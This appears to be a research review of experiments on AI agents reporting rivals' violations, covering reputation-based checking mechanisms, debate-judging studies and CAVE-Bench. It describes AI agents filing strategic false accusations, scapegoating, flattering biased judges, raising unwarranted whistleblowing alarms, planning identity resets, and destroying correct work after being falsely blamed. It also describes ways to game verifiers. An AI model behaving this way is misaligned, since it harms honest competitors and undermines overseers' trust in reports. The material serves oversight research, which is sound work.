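The AI model GPT-5-mini decided which agents had broken the rules and therefore which reports counted as false. Ye and Steinhardt compared its decisions with those of a more expensive system using GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 89% of marketing agents, 81% of chatbots and 82% of fishing agents. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5-mini had missed a violation.

Of the agents that GPT-5-mini cleared, a stronger system found violations by 13% in marketing, 28% in chatbots and 37% in fishing. The researchers conclude that their estimates of rule-breaking are conservative. But the missed violations can also make reports look less accurate than they are, since a report against a violator that GPT-5-mini cleared would count as false. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably true. These errors can't easily explain the main pattern, however, because GPT-5-mini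 missed the largest share in fishing, where the finetuned agents' reports were still rated mostly accurate.

GPT-5-mini also read the agents' private reasoning, which the other agents couldn't see. An agent that planned a deception but hid it well could count as a violator, and a competitor that reported it for purely selfish reasons would get credit for an accurate report.

The division into good and bad agents is artificial too. Real companies' agents would probably range from scrupulous to dishonest, and half of them are unlikely to be as bad as these. The models had 80 billion and 120 billion parameters and were well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. More capable models might abuse the system more skilfully, for instance by waiting for a plausible case or making up better evidence, but they might also be better at recognising real violations. We can't tell from the simulations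 which effect would be larger.

### Debates in which the loser disappears

Another experiment put stronger models under competitive pressure, but it measured how they argued, not whether they falsely accused each other of breaking rules. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that only one could win and that the loser would get no benefits and leave the platform. The tasks were search questions with a correct answer, open research questions and short persuasive essays.

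An AI judge scored each contribution for flattery, exaggerating its own merits, attacking opponents and provoking emotion. The combined score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on the search questions, from 0.25 to 1.15 on the research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on the essays. A measure of factual accuracy on the essays also fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the share of correct answers to the search questions fell from 24% to 20%.

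The scores for competitive behavior were about six times higher on the two open-ended tasks than on the search questions. Similarly, students in the envelope experiment distorted quality ratings more readily than counts. A rule against "misleading" advertising is therefore likely to lead to more exaggerated reports than a limit on the number of messages an agent may send.

In one version, the models voted each round on which proposal was worst, and the majority's choice became public. This voting made the debates less hostile, and the results roughly matched the models' ranking on a public leaderboard, so the votes weren't mainly sabotage. But as models dropped out over the rounds, the remaining models' explanations contained more attacks and more scapegoating, which Ma and colleagues define as deliberately judging an opponent harshly to protect oneself. Scapegoating is the closest the experiment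 comes to strategic reporting, and its increase suggests that a short trial could miss abuse that develops as the stakes rise.

The debates were also less competitive when a neutral judge commented on the substance of each proposal. On the essays, the score for competitive behavior fell from 1.18 to 0.71. When the judge instead favored certain models whatever they wrote, several models began to flatter it. Adding six more models made little difference, just as the number of agents had little effect on false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

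After each debate, the researchers told every model in turn that it had won or lost and asked for its view. When told they had lost, three of the four always accepted the result, and Claude Opus 4 named someone else as more deserving of the penalty in only 1.8% of cases. The models had blustered during the debates but rarely tried to shift the penalty afterwards. However, the questionnaire was hypothetical, and accusing someone else would not have spared them the penalty.

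### False alarms and biased grades without a competitor

AI systems also make unjustified reports when they have no competitor to harm. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages test scenarios for another. Researchers used it to place models in fictional organisations where they came across apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to alert outsiders even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than weighing the harm.

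Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues also studied whistleblowing in 2025, using staged scenarios that included actual misconduct. How often models contacted outsiders varied widely between model families. Models did so more often when the instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or they had more obvious alternatives.

None of these models stood to gain from the accusation, so the false alarms are errors, not strategic reports. But a company could exploit the same sensitivity by adding a few high-minded sentences to its monitor's instructions, making it report rivals more often without telling it to lie. The instructions would look innocent, and the monitor's reasoning would show no selfish motive because there would be none. A verifier could detect this by running the monitor on harmless cases from several companies and comparing how often it raises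 an alarm for each.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models tend to prefer their own summaries to those written by other models or people, even when human readers consider them equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing preferred it more strongly. Nobody had offered the models a reward for favoring themselves, which was also true of the inflated grades that Kim and colleagues found. But when a model grades a competitor, this bias may have the same effect as deliberately marking the competitor down.

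The bias can also favor the target, as in the peer-preservation tests, so a developer can't predict from the competitive incentive alone whether a monitor's reports will be too harsh or too lenient. To isolate the incentive's effect, the developer could give the same model the same transcripts twice, once with a reward for the target's removal and once without, and compare the reports. Errors that appeared both times would have another cause.

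## Experiments with checks, penalties and reputation scores for AI reporters

False reports did so much damage in the marketing and chatbot simulations partly because every report removed its target. Ye and Steinhardt ran the same simulations with four other mechanisms, which check reports before removing anyone. The mechanisms differ mainly in what happens to a reporter whose report fails the check.

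### Five ways to handle a report

- Naive is the original version, without any check.
- Checked sends each report to a verifier, the very small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier reads the rules, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason. The system removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
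- RepVote gives every reporter a reputation score based on how its past reports checked out. It calls the verifier only when the agents accusing a target have enough reputation between them.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, except that each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more than the last one would have.

In RepVote, a reporter with $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones has the reputation

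$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. When a reporter accuses a target, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the system calls the verifier, updates the reputation of every reporter that contributed and resets the score to zero. A new reporter can therefore trigger a check alone, while one with a reputation of 0.50 needs further reports against the same target. The system doesn't remove a target without a check, even if the reporter has a perfect reputation.

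EscRepVote changes only the penalty for false reports:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Ye and Steinhardt set $k$ to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For a reporter with no valid reports, the scores are:

| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

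Two reporters who have each filed two false reports can still trigger a check together under RepVote. Under EscRepVote it takes four of them.

### Mixing true and false reports

A dishonest reporter can protect its reputation by also filing true reports. Under RepVote, two valid reports offset each false one. A reporter with 20 valid reports and 10 false ones has a score of 22/33, the same as its starting score. It can therefore lie in a third of its reports indefinitely, and every report will still trigger a check.

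Counting each false report three times, without escalation, raises the price to six valid reports per lie. The reporter can still lie in one report out of seven indefinitely. Under EscRepVote, the number of valid reports it needs to stay at 2/3 or above is

$$v \ge 3f(f+1)$$

Under EscRepVote, a reporter needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two, 36 to offset three and 330 to offset ten. Out of 300 reports, a reporter could make 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed threefold penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

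Agents that mix good and bad conduct are harder to catch in other systems too. *DART* (2026) scores agents on the quality of their work. In its simulation, one malicious agent's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds, while two others that sometimes did honest work lost theirs more gradually.

In these simulations half of the agents were bad, so a dishonest reporter had plenty of real violations to report. True reports may be harder to make where violations are rare. However, the formulas give the same credit for reporting a trivial violation as a serious one, and they reward an exaggerated report if the verifier upholds it. A firm could earn credit by reporting many small lapses by companies it doesn't compete with, and save its few false reports for its main rival.

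### Honest reporters who make mistakes

Escalation also punishes honest reporters who file often. If the verifier rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's EscRepVote score falls from 0.67 after 20 reports to 0.36 after 100, when its RepVote score would be 0.89. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score eventually falls to zero for any fixed share of false reports above zero, and the proof applies to mistakes as well as lies. Their simulations lasted only 15 rounds, which may be too short for this effect to matter.

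One remedy is to give old reports less weight over time. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn halves the weight of past ratings every three days. If reporters were rated this way, honest ones could recover from old mistakes, but a dishonest one could also clear its record by staying quiet for a few weeks.

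A low score can also prevent the system from learning that the score is wrong. When Chard and colleagues' simulated agents refused to deal with anyone rated below 0.5, they scored only 0.07 at identifying bad agents, where 1 is perfect, because they had no new experience of them. Agents that chose partners at random scored 1.00. RepVote and EscRepVote update a reporter's score only after a check, so an honest reporter with a bad start may rarely get a chance to improve it. Randomly checking a few reports from low-scoring reporters would help.

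### Results in 12 settings

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in the three simulations with four types of bad agent, eight times per setting. The penalty was removal, and after every round they calculated the share of bad agents removed (the true positive rate) and the share of good agents removed (the false positive rate). The score given earlier for Naive, normalized AUC, is the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, divided by the area that random removal would give over the same range of false positive rates.

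For example, suppose a mechanism's line runs straight from removing nobody to removing 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. The area under its line is 0.06, and the area for random removal is 0.02, so it scores 3. A mechanism that stops at 6% of violators and 2% of compliant agents also scores 3, although it leaves 94% of violators in place.

The best score in each row is in bold:

| Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
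|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing: told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing: hints about removing rivals | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing: told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots: finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots: told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
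| Chatbots: hints about removing rivals | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots: told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing: finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing: told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing: hints about removing rivals | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing: told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

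EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Its lowest score was 1.77, while every other mechanism scored 1.25 or below in at least one setting. This makes it the best choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. Even with its tiny verifier, Checked did at least as well as Naive in every setting, and usually much better.

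The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The same version of EscRepVote was also run in a separate test, with four runs per setting instead of eight. Its score against finetuned marketing agents was 3.40 in that test and 2.76 in the table, and its score against chatbots told to win was 3.13 in that test and 3.93 in the table. The separate test compared values of $k$ from 1 to 7 in nine settings. A $k$ of 3 was best in six of them and a $k$ of 1 in none, but there was no clear pattern in the other three. Ye and Steinhardt tested $k$ in the same simulations as the mechanisms, so EscRepVote may do less well elsewhere.

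### Why removing mistaken reporters backfires

Backfire had the best score in five of the six settings where the instructions encouraged agents to abuse the reporting system. Agents that lie constantly give the verifier many chances to reject a report, and Backfire removes an agent after one rejection.

Honest reporters face the same risk. If one report in ten fails, an honest agent has a 21% chance of surviving 15 reports. Some failed reports are the reporter's mistakes, but others are true reports of violations that the verifier missed or was unsure about. Against finetuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Against marketing agents told to win, Backfire ended up removing about as many violators as EscRepVote, but about twice the share of compliant agents.

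In EscRepVote, an agent that files a false report loses influence, but the system removes it only if a report against it is upheld. This protects compliant agents, but in some settings the system takes longer to remove bad ones.

### The cost of checking

Ye and Steinhardt hoped that reputation scores would also reduce the amount of checking, since the verifier can ignore reports from unreliable agents. The scores improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce the verifier's work. With EscRepVote, the verifier processed less text than with Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but the amount ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's, with a simple average of 99%. With Backfire, it ranged from 14% to 197% and averaged about 95%.

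One possible reason is that a mechanism that removes fewer agents leaves more of them to file reports and be reported. The work of checking reports also matters little when the verifier is a tiny model, but it would matter far more if each check took a human auditor several days.

### Filtering false reports or discouraging them

Reputation scores could filter out reports from unreliable agents, or they could discourage agents from filing false reports at all. The simulations mostly test the filtering. In their published instructions, Ye and Steinhardt told agents that a report might get its target banned, but didn't mention reputation scores or penalties for false reports. The system also didn't notify agents when the verifier rejected their reports. The results also provide little evidence about the chilling effect, because honest agents had no reason to fear a penalty they didn't know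 about.

A penalty alone may not change how AI agents behave. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market where AI merchants write product listings and often invent product features. Customer complaints lower a merchant's rating, which reduces its sales. This barely reduced the lying unless merchants also received a short note after a drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. When they kept that lesson in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points in two open-weight models, 34 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini.

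Those merchants lied about their own products, not about their competitors, and stronger models may work out what a penalty was for without a note. Still, a platform that fines AI reporters should tell them which report led to the fine.

### Reporters who act together

Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents could send each other messages but rarely used them to organise reports, so the simulations are a weak test of coordinated accusations. Researchers have put other reputation systems through harder tests. In one of Chard and colleagues' simulations, some agents gave every other agent the lowest possible rating. Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while these slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all the honest agents as the slanderers approached half of the population.

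In Cairn, an unrated agent has a score of 0.50. One rating of zero lowers it only to 0.46, but ten lower it to 0.18. A small competitor that few agents have dealt with would therefore be vulnerable even if slanderers were rare overall, because they could still make up most of its raters. A verifier would reduce this risk, since accusations would then only determine whether a check takes place.

Agents can also check accusations against their own experience. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use public gossip about who had helped whom to decide whether to give up some of their own reward to help each other. They added two agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the language models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two colluders. However, the colluders could be identified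 because they never helped. A firm that lied only about its rival and otherwise behaved well would be much harder to identify.

Copies of one AI system can look like independent witnesses. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, that answer the same question. Its method limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model. It also examines each new answer regardless of the agent's record, to catch agents that build up a good reputation before they attack. In eight tests of such attacks on programming tasks, it beat the best of seven other methods in five, by one to three percentage points, and tied in two. A reporting system could limit copies in the same way if it knew which model each reporter used, but it would also discount reports from honest firms that happened to use the same model.

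Complaint systems without a verifier are also vulnerable to fake complaints from rivals. Yang and colleagues' method ignores complaints up to a margin above the normal background rate. In simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under this method, compared with 96% under a standard reputation formula. With a background rate of 5%, the method ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, so a rival that faked complaints from another 5% of buyers would push an honest merchant over the limit. The penalty for each excess complaint is also up to 4.6 times heavier for highly rated merchants, because buyers check their claims less, so false complaints would do the most damage to the strongest competitor. This attack remains untested because the simulated complaints came from buyers who made random mistakes.

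### Starting again under a new name

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a removed agent can't return and no agent can open a second account. On a real platform, a reporter with two false reports could abandon its score of 0.17 and open a new account with a score of 0.67. It would otherwise need 18 valid reports to get back to that level. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes this incentive to build a valuable reputation, misuse it and then drop the identity.

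In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), researchers questioned AI sellers in a market that relied only on reputation. In 63% of cases, the sellers showed signs of planning to return under a new identity, and every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when its reputation would no longer matter. Although these were only plans, a developer about to retire a model would have just as little reason to protect the model's reporting record.

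ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identities of AI agents and feedback about them on a blockchain. Owners can't rate their own agents, but an owner can easily get around this by opening a new account. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains. They found that 59% to 91% of reviewers on each blockchain appeared to be coordinated, judging by which accounts had received their first money from the same source. This may be an overestimate, because one source can fund many unrelated users.

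Lowering a competitor's score was just as easy. The registry puts almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single extreme rating would have reduced the average of the most-reviewed agent, which had 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero. On the cheapest of the three blockchains, a rating typically cost less than a third of a cent. Most of the suspicious activity looked like mass-produced feedback, not attacks on particular rivals. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the mean, limiting each reviewer's influence and giving weight to reviewers with evidence of a real transaction.

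Another option is to trust newcomers less, as *Deliberative Curation* (2026) does by limiting the voting weight of new agents. If EscRepVote started reporters at 1/3, it would take two newcomers to trigger a check. But an honest newcomer who was the only witness might then be unable to trigger one. Requiring a bond instead would avoid this problem.

### Attacks on the verifier

The verifier reads the reporter's stated reason, so a reporter could include a misleading argument or hidden instructions in it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they didn't test this. Reputation scores could make such an attack worse, because each false report the verifier accepts raises the reporter's score. A firm that found a type of false accusation that the verifier always accepted would end up with an excellent reputation. To catch this, the platform could have a more reliable judge recheck a random sample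 of upheld reports.

### Penalties other than removal

Removal is the only penalty in all five mechanisms, and it gives rivals the most to gain. If permanent removal from a 15-round competition is worth 100 to a rival, a one-round suspension is worth about 7. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspensions and limits on how often an agent may act. These would also do less harm to agents punished by mistake, but they would deter violations less.

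Financial penalties are another possibility. In the simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), filing a complaint costs 1. A target found guilty pays 5, of which the victim receives 3, and a complainer whose complaint is found to be false pays a further fine of 2. An agent that files a false complaint therefore gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so false complaints are profitable only if they succeed more than 60% of the time. If the complainer also gains 5 from its rival's loss, the threshold drops to 30%.

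Ye and Steinhardt also propose sometimes requiring agents to review another agent chosen at random. A firm could still lie in such a review, but on a platform with 64 agents it would be assigned its closest competitor only once in 63 reviews on average.

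## Experiments on whether judges can tell true accusations from false ones

Reputation scores, bonds and fines work only if the verifier upholds true reports much more often than false ones. The earlier examples assumed that it upholds 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. Experiments with AI and human judges suggest that real verifiers could do much worse. In most of these experiments the accuser had nothing to gain from the target's failure, so they are better evidence of how judges handle mistakes and persuasion than of how they handle rivals.

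### Accusations in a game of hidden roles

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and the rest are villagers. Each day the players discuss who the wolves are and vote someone out. The wolves win by getting rid of villagers, so they gain from false accusations, much as a rival firm would.

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play 200 games, each with two wolves and five players on the village side. The researchers collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, and tested how 40 configurations of open-weight models reacted to them. The models had between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters, and some were tested twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

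Each model took the place of a surviving villager. It read the game so far and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). Then it read the accusation and stated how far its view of each player had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

A direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 when the accuser was on the village side and 0.74 when the accuser was a hidden wolf. Messages that only suggested the target might be a wolf raised suspicion by 0.49 and 0.30, respectively. An accuser therefore gains by overstating its certainty. Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent, even when the accuser was a wolf.

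When the models already trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the target rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). The truth of the accusation also made little difference. Trusted wolves raised suspicion by 0.97 when they falsely accused a villager and by 0.89 when they correctly accused their fellow wolf.

Larger models did better with accusers they already distrusted. The table shows how suspicion changed after a wolf accused someone. The last row comes from a preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

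| Model size (parameters) | Target, wolf trusted | Target, wolf distrusted | Wolf itself, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | +0.72 | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| 5–9 billion | +1.18 | +0.26 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 billion | +0.97 | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | +1.00 | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 | −0.62 | +0.87 |

When a wolf they already distrusted accused another player, the smallest models took the accusation as evidence against that player, and even as a sign that the wolf was honest. The largest models did the reverse. Wolves have a motive to accuse villagers, so an accusation from a probable wolf counts against the accuser and slightly in favor of the target. Larger models were also better at spotting wolves before the accusation, so their distrust was more often deserved.

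Judging an accusation by how much the model trusts the accuser doesn't help against a liar with a good reputation, and it penalises honest players whom the models distrust. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, a villager's true accusation raised suspicion of the wolf by 0.92 if the model trusted the villager and by only 0.11 if it didn't. In the closed models, an accusation from a distrusted villager lowered suspicion of the target by 0.46.

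A verifier that knows who filed a report could make the same two mistakes, believing a false report from a firm with a good record or dismissing a true one from a firm with a bad record. Withholding the reporter's name from the verifier would reduce both risks. The platform could still use reputation scores to decide which reports to check, as RepVote and EscRepVote do.

The game differs from a real investigation because the models could only read the conversation and had no logs to examine. Yang and colleagues also reminded each model of its earlier rating before asking for the shift, which may have anchored its answer.

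A smaller and older experiment suggests that models can be better at lying than at detecting lies. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran a similar game with three traitors and seven honest players, all copies of the same model. Honest GPT-4o players cast only 10% of their votes against traitors, compared with 56% for honest DeepSeek-V3 players. Random votes in the first round would have gone to a traitor about 38% of the time, so the GPT-4o players were being led towards innocent targets. But their opponents were also GPT-4o, and each model played only ten games.

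### When the target believes the accusation

A false accusation can do damage before a verifier sees it if the accused system believes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an AI agent's correct work is blamed for a later problem.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a security error. The agent can see that the setting was approved. The evidence that would settle the dispute is on the certificate provider's system, which the agent can't reach, so the agent should keep the setting and ask for that evidence. If it deletes the setting, the site loses its secure connection.

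Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged its correct work in 60.06% of runs. The rate was 48.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.66% for Claude Opus 5 and 12.50% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest in the group. The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, so these figures don't depend on an AI judge.

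Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then changed work that had been correct. Qwen-3.5-9B accepted the blame in 68.73% of runs, including 95% of the runs in which it caused damage. Stronger models more often found the evidence in their favor and made the change anyway. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11.52% of runs, more than half of the runs in which it caused damage. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that deleting the setting would disable the secure connection, but it still deleted the setting.

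Mao and colleagues treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's beliefs. The agent cannot disprove the accusation, and a complaint from a senior colleague looks like a request to act on it. Damage was worst when the accuser spoke with authority. When the accusation was in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made the harmful change in 39.7% of runs.

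Agents also used the evidence less when they had just finished the work themselves than when they had inherited it with saved records. A written record may give an agent something to rely on, so a company that expects accusations from rivals could have its agents document why they made each important decision.

A confession by an AI system is therefore weak evidence of a violation. A verifier that asked the target whether it had broken a rule and treated "yes" as proof would penalise many innocent systems. If a rival could get a message to the target's agent, it might also persuade the agent to sabotage its owner's work without involving the verifier. The accusations in CAVE-Bench were scripted, and no competing AI system received a reward when the target failed.

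The researchers then tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different agent tools:

- **Evidence rule.** A written instruction told the agent not to undo verified work without new evidence that it could check.
- **Block on irreversible actions.** The software stopped such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time.
- **Triggered block.** The software did the same, but only after a warning signal detected a likely false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

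| Safeguard | Runs where the agent accepted blame | Runs with damage | Average share of later events that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Block on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Triggered block | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The triggered block cut the harm by 74%, but the written rule did nearly as well and is much simpler. However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. Nobody has yet shown that these safeguards let agents correct real faults.

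### Debate when the judge lacks the evidence

If the target's response is unreliable, the verifier could hear arguments from both the accuser and the target. Debate theory predicts that this helps when lies are harder to defend than to refute. Experiments with language models began testing this prediction on a larger scale in 2024.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

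*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using weak AI models as judges. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

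Debaters in both experiments mostly defended assigned answers, so a debater won if the judge chose its answer but gained nothing else from its opponent's failure. The hidden story also favored debate because both debaters could read and quote it accurately, like two firms disputing a training log that both can see. A reporter usually can't see its rival's log.

### What a critic adds when everyone can see the work

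*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format closer to reporting. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic with the same abilities said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic had no stake in the solver's failure.

Adding the impartial critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the solver argue unopposed. In those three pairs, accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

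The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did less of its own checking. Among transcripts where the judge gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues say such judges treat the critic's view as testimony to summarise. They recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

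Letting the solver and critic answer each other had no measurable benefit. Verification could therefore use fewer resources by skipping this exchange, but the result may hold only because these critics had no reason to lie.

### Human and AI judges with beliefs of their own

A verifier may have an opinion about the target before it hears any arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers then assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for the true claim and another to argue for the false one. Neither debater had a stake in the result.

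Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions with two possible answers. Accuracy didn't improve when judges heard only one AI system argue for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). So debate corrected some false beliefs, but judges still got more than four in ten verdicts wrong.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Debate may therefore strengthen some AI verifiers' existing suspicion of a firm instead of correcting it.

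Panels of human judges did better than individuals. The researchers combined the judges' separate verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, and the accuracy of the combined verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion could make the verdicts of AI panels worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Minority judges in panels that mixed different models did the reverse, giving up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A reporting system that uses several AI verifiers should therefore mix models, and it would often do best to collect their verdicts separately.

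### Choosing between the culprit and an innocent suspect

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) put human judges in almost exactly the position of a verifier with one true and one false accusation. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the real culprit.

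The researchers instructed some debaters to use one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or writing at greater length. All debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. This figure may overstate the effect of a typical trick, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

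Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. The difference could mean that speaking first is a large advantage, which would favor the reporter in a reporting system. It could also mean that two of the four stories were harder than the other two, because each story had a fixed speaking order.

The two figures average to an accuracy of about 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers made the task difficult by choosing, in each story, the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. A strategic reporter would similarly choose the accusation that looked most plausible.

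Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick, and those who did were less likely to favor that side. Participants who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who relied on evidence may already have been more careful people. Still, the finding is a reason for a verifier to try requiring every report to cite a log entry or other record, which would be easy to do.

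The debaters had assigned sides and no reward for winning. Liu and colleagues also told them which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI systems would discover such tricks for themselves.

### A critic that is paid when the target fails

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* partly answers that question, because it trained a critic whose reward rose as the solver's fell. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash series to act as both the solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and the critic, which commented on the answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct.

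If $r$ is the share of votes that accepted the answer, the rewards were

$$\text{solver} = r, \qquad \text{critic} = 1 - r$$

If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic could not increase its reward by acknowledging that an answer was right.

Early in training, the critic often conceded when the solver was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, and it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and another was to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both versions.

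Ye and Steinhardt's "good" agents filed few false reports, but nobody had trained them on a competitive reward. A company could train its monitor on such a reward and still give it written instructions with no flaws, so an auditor who read only the instructions would find nothing wrong.

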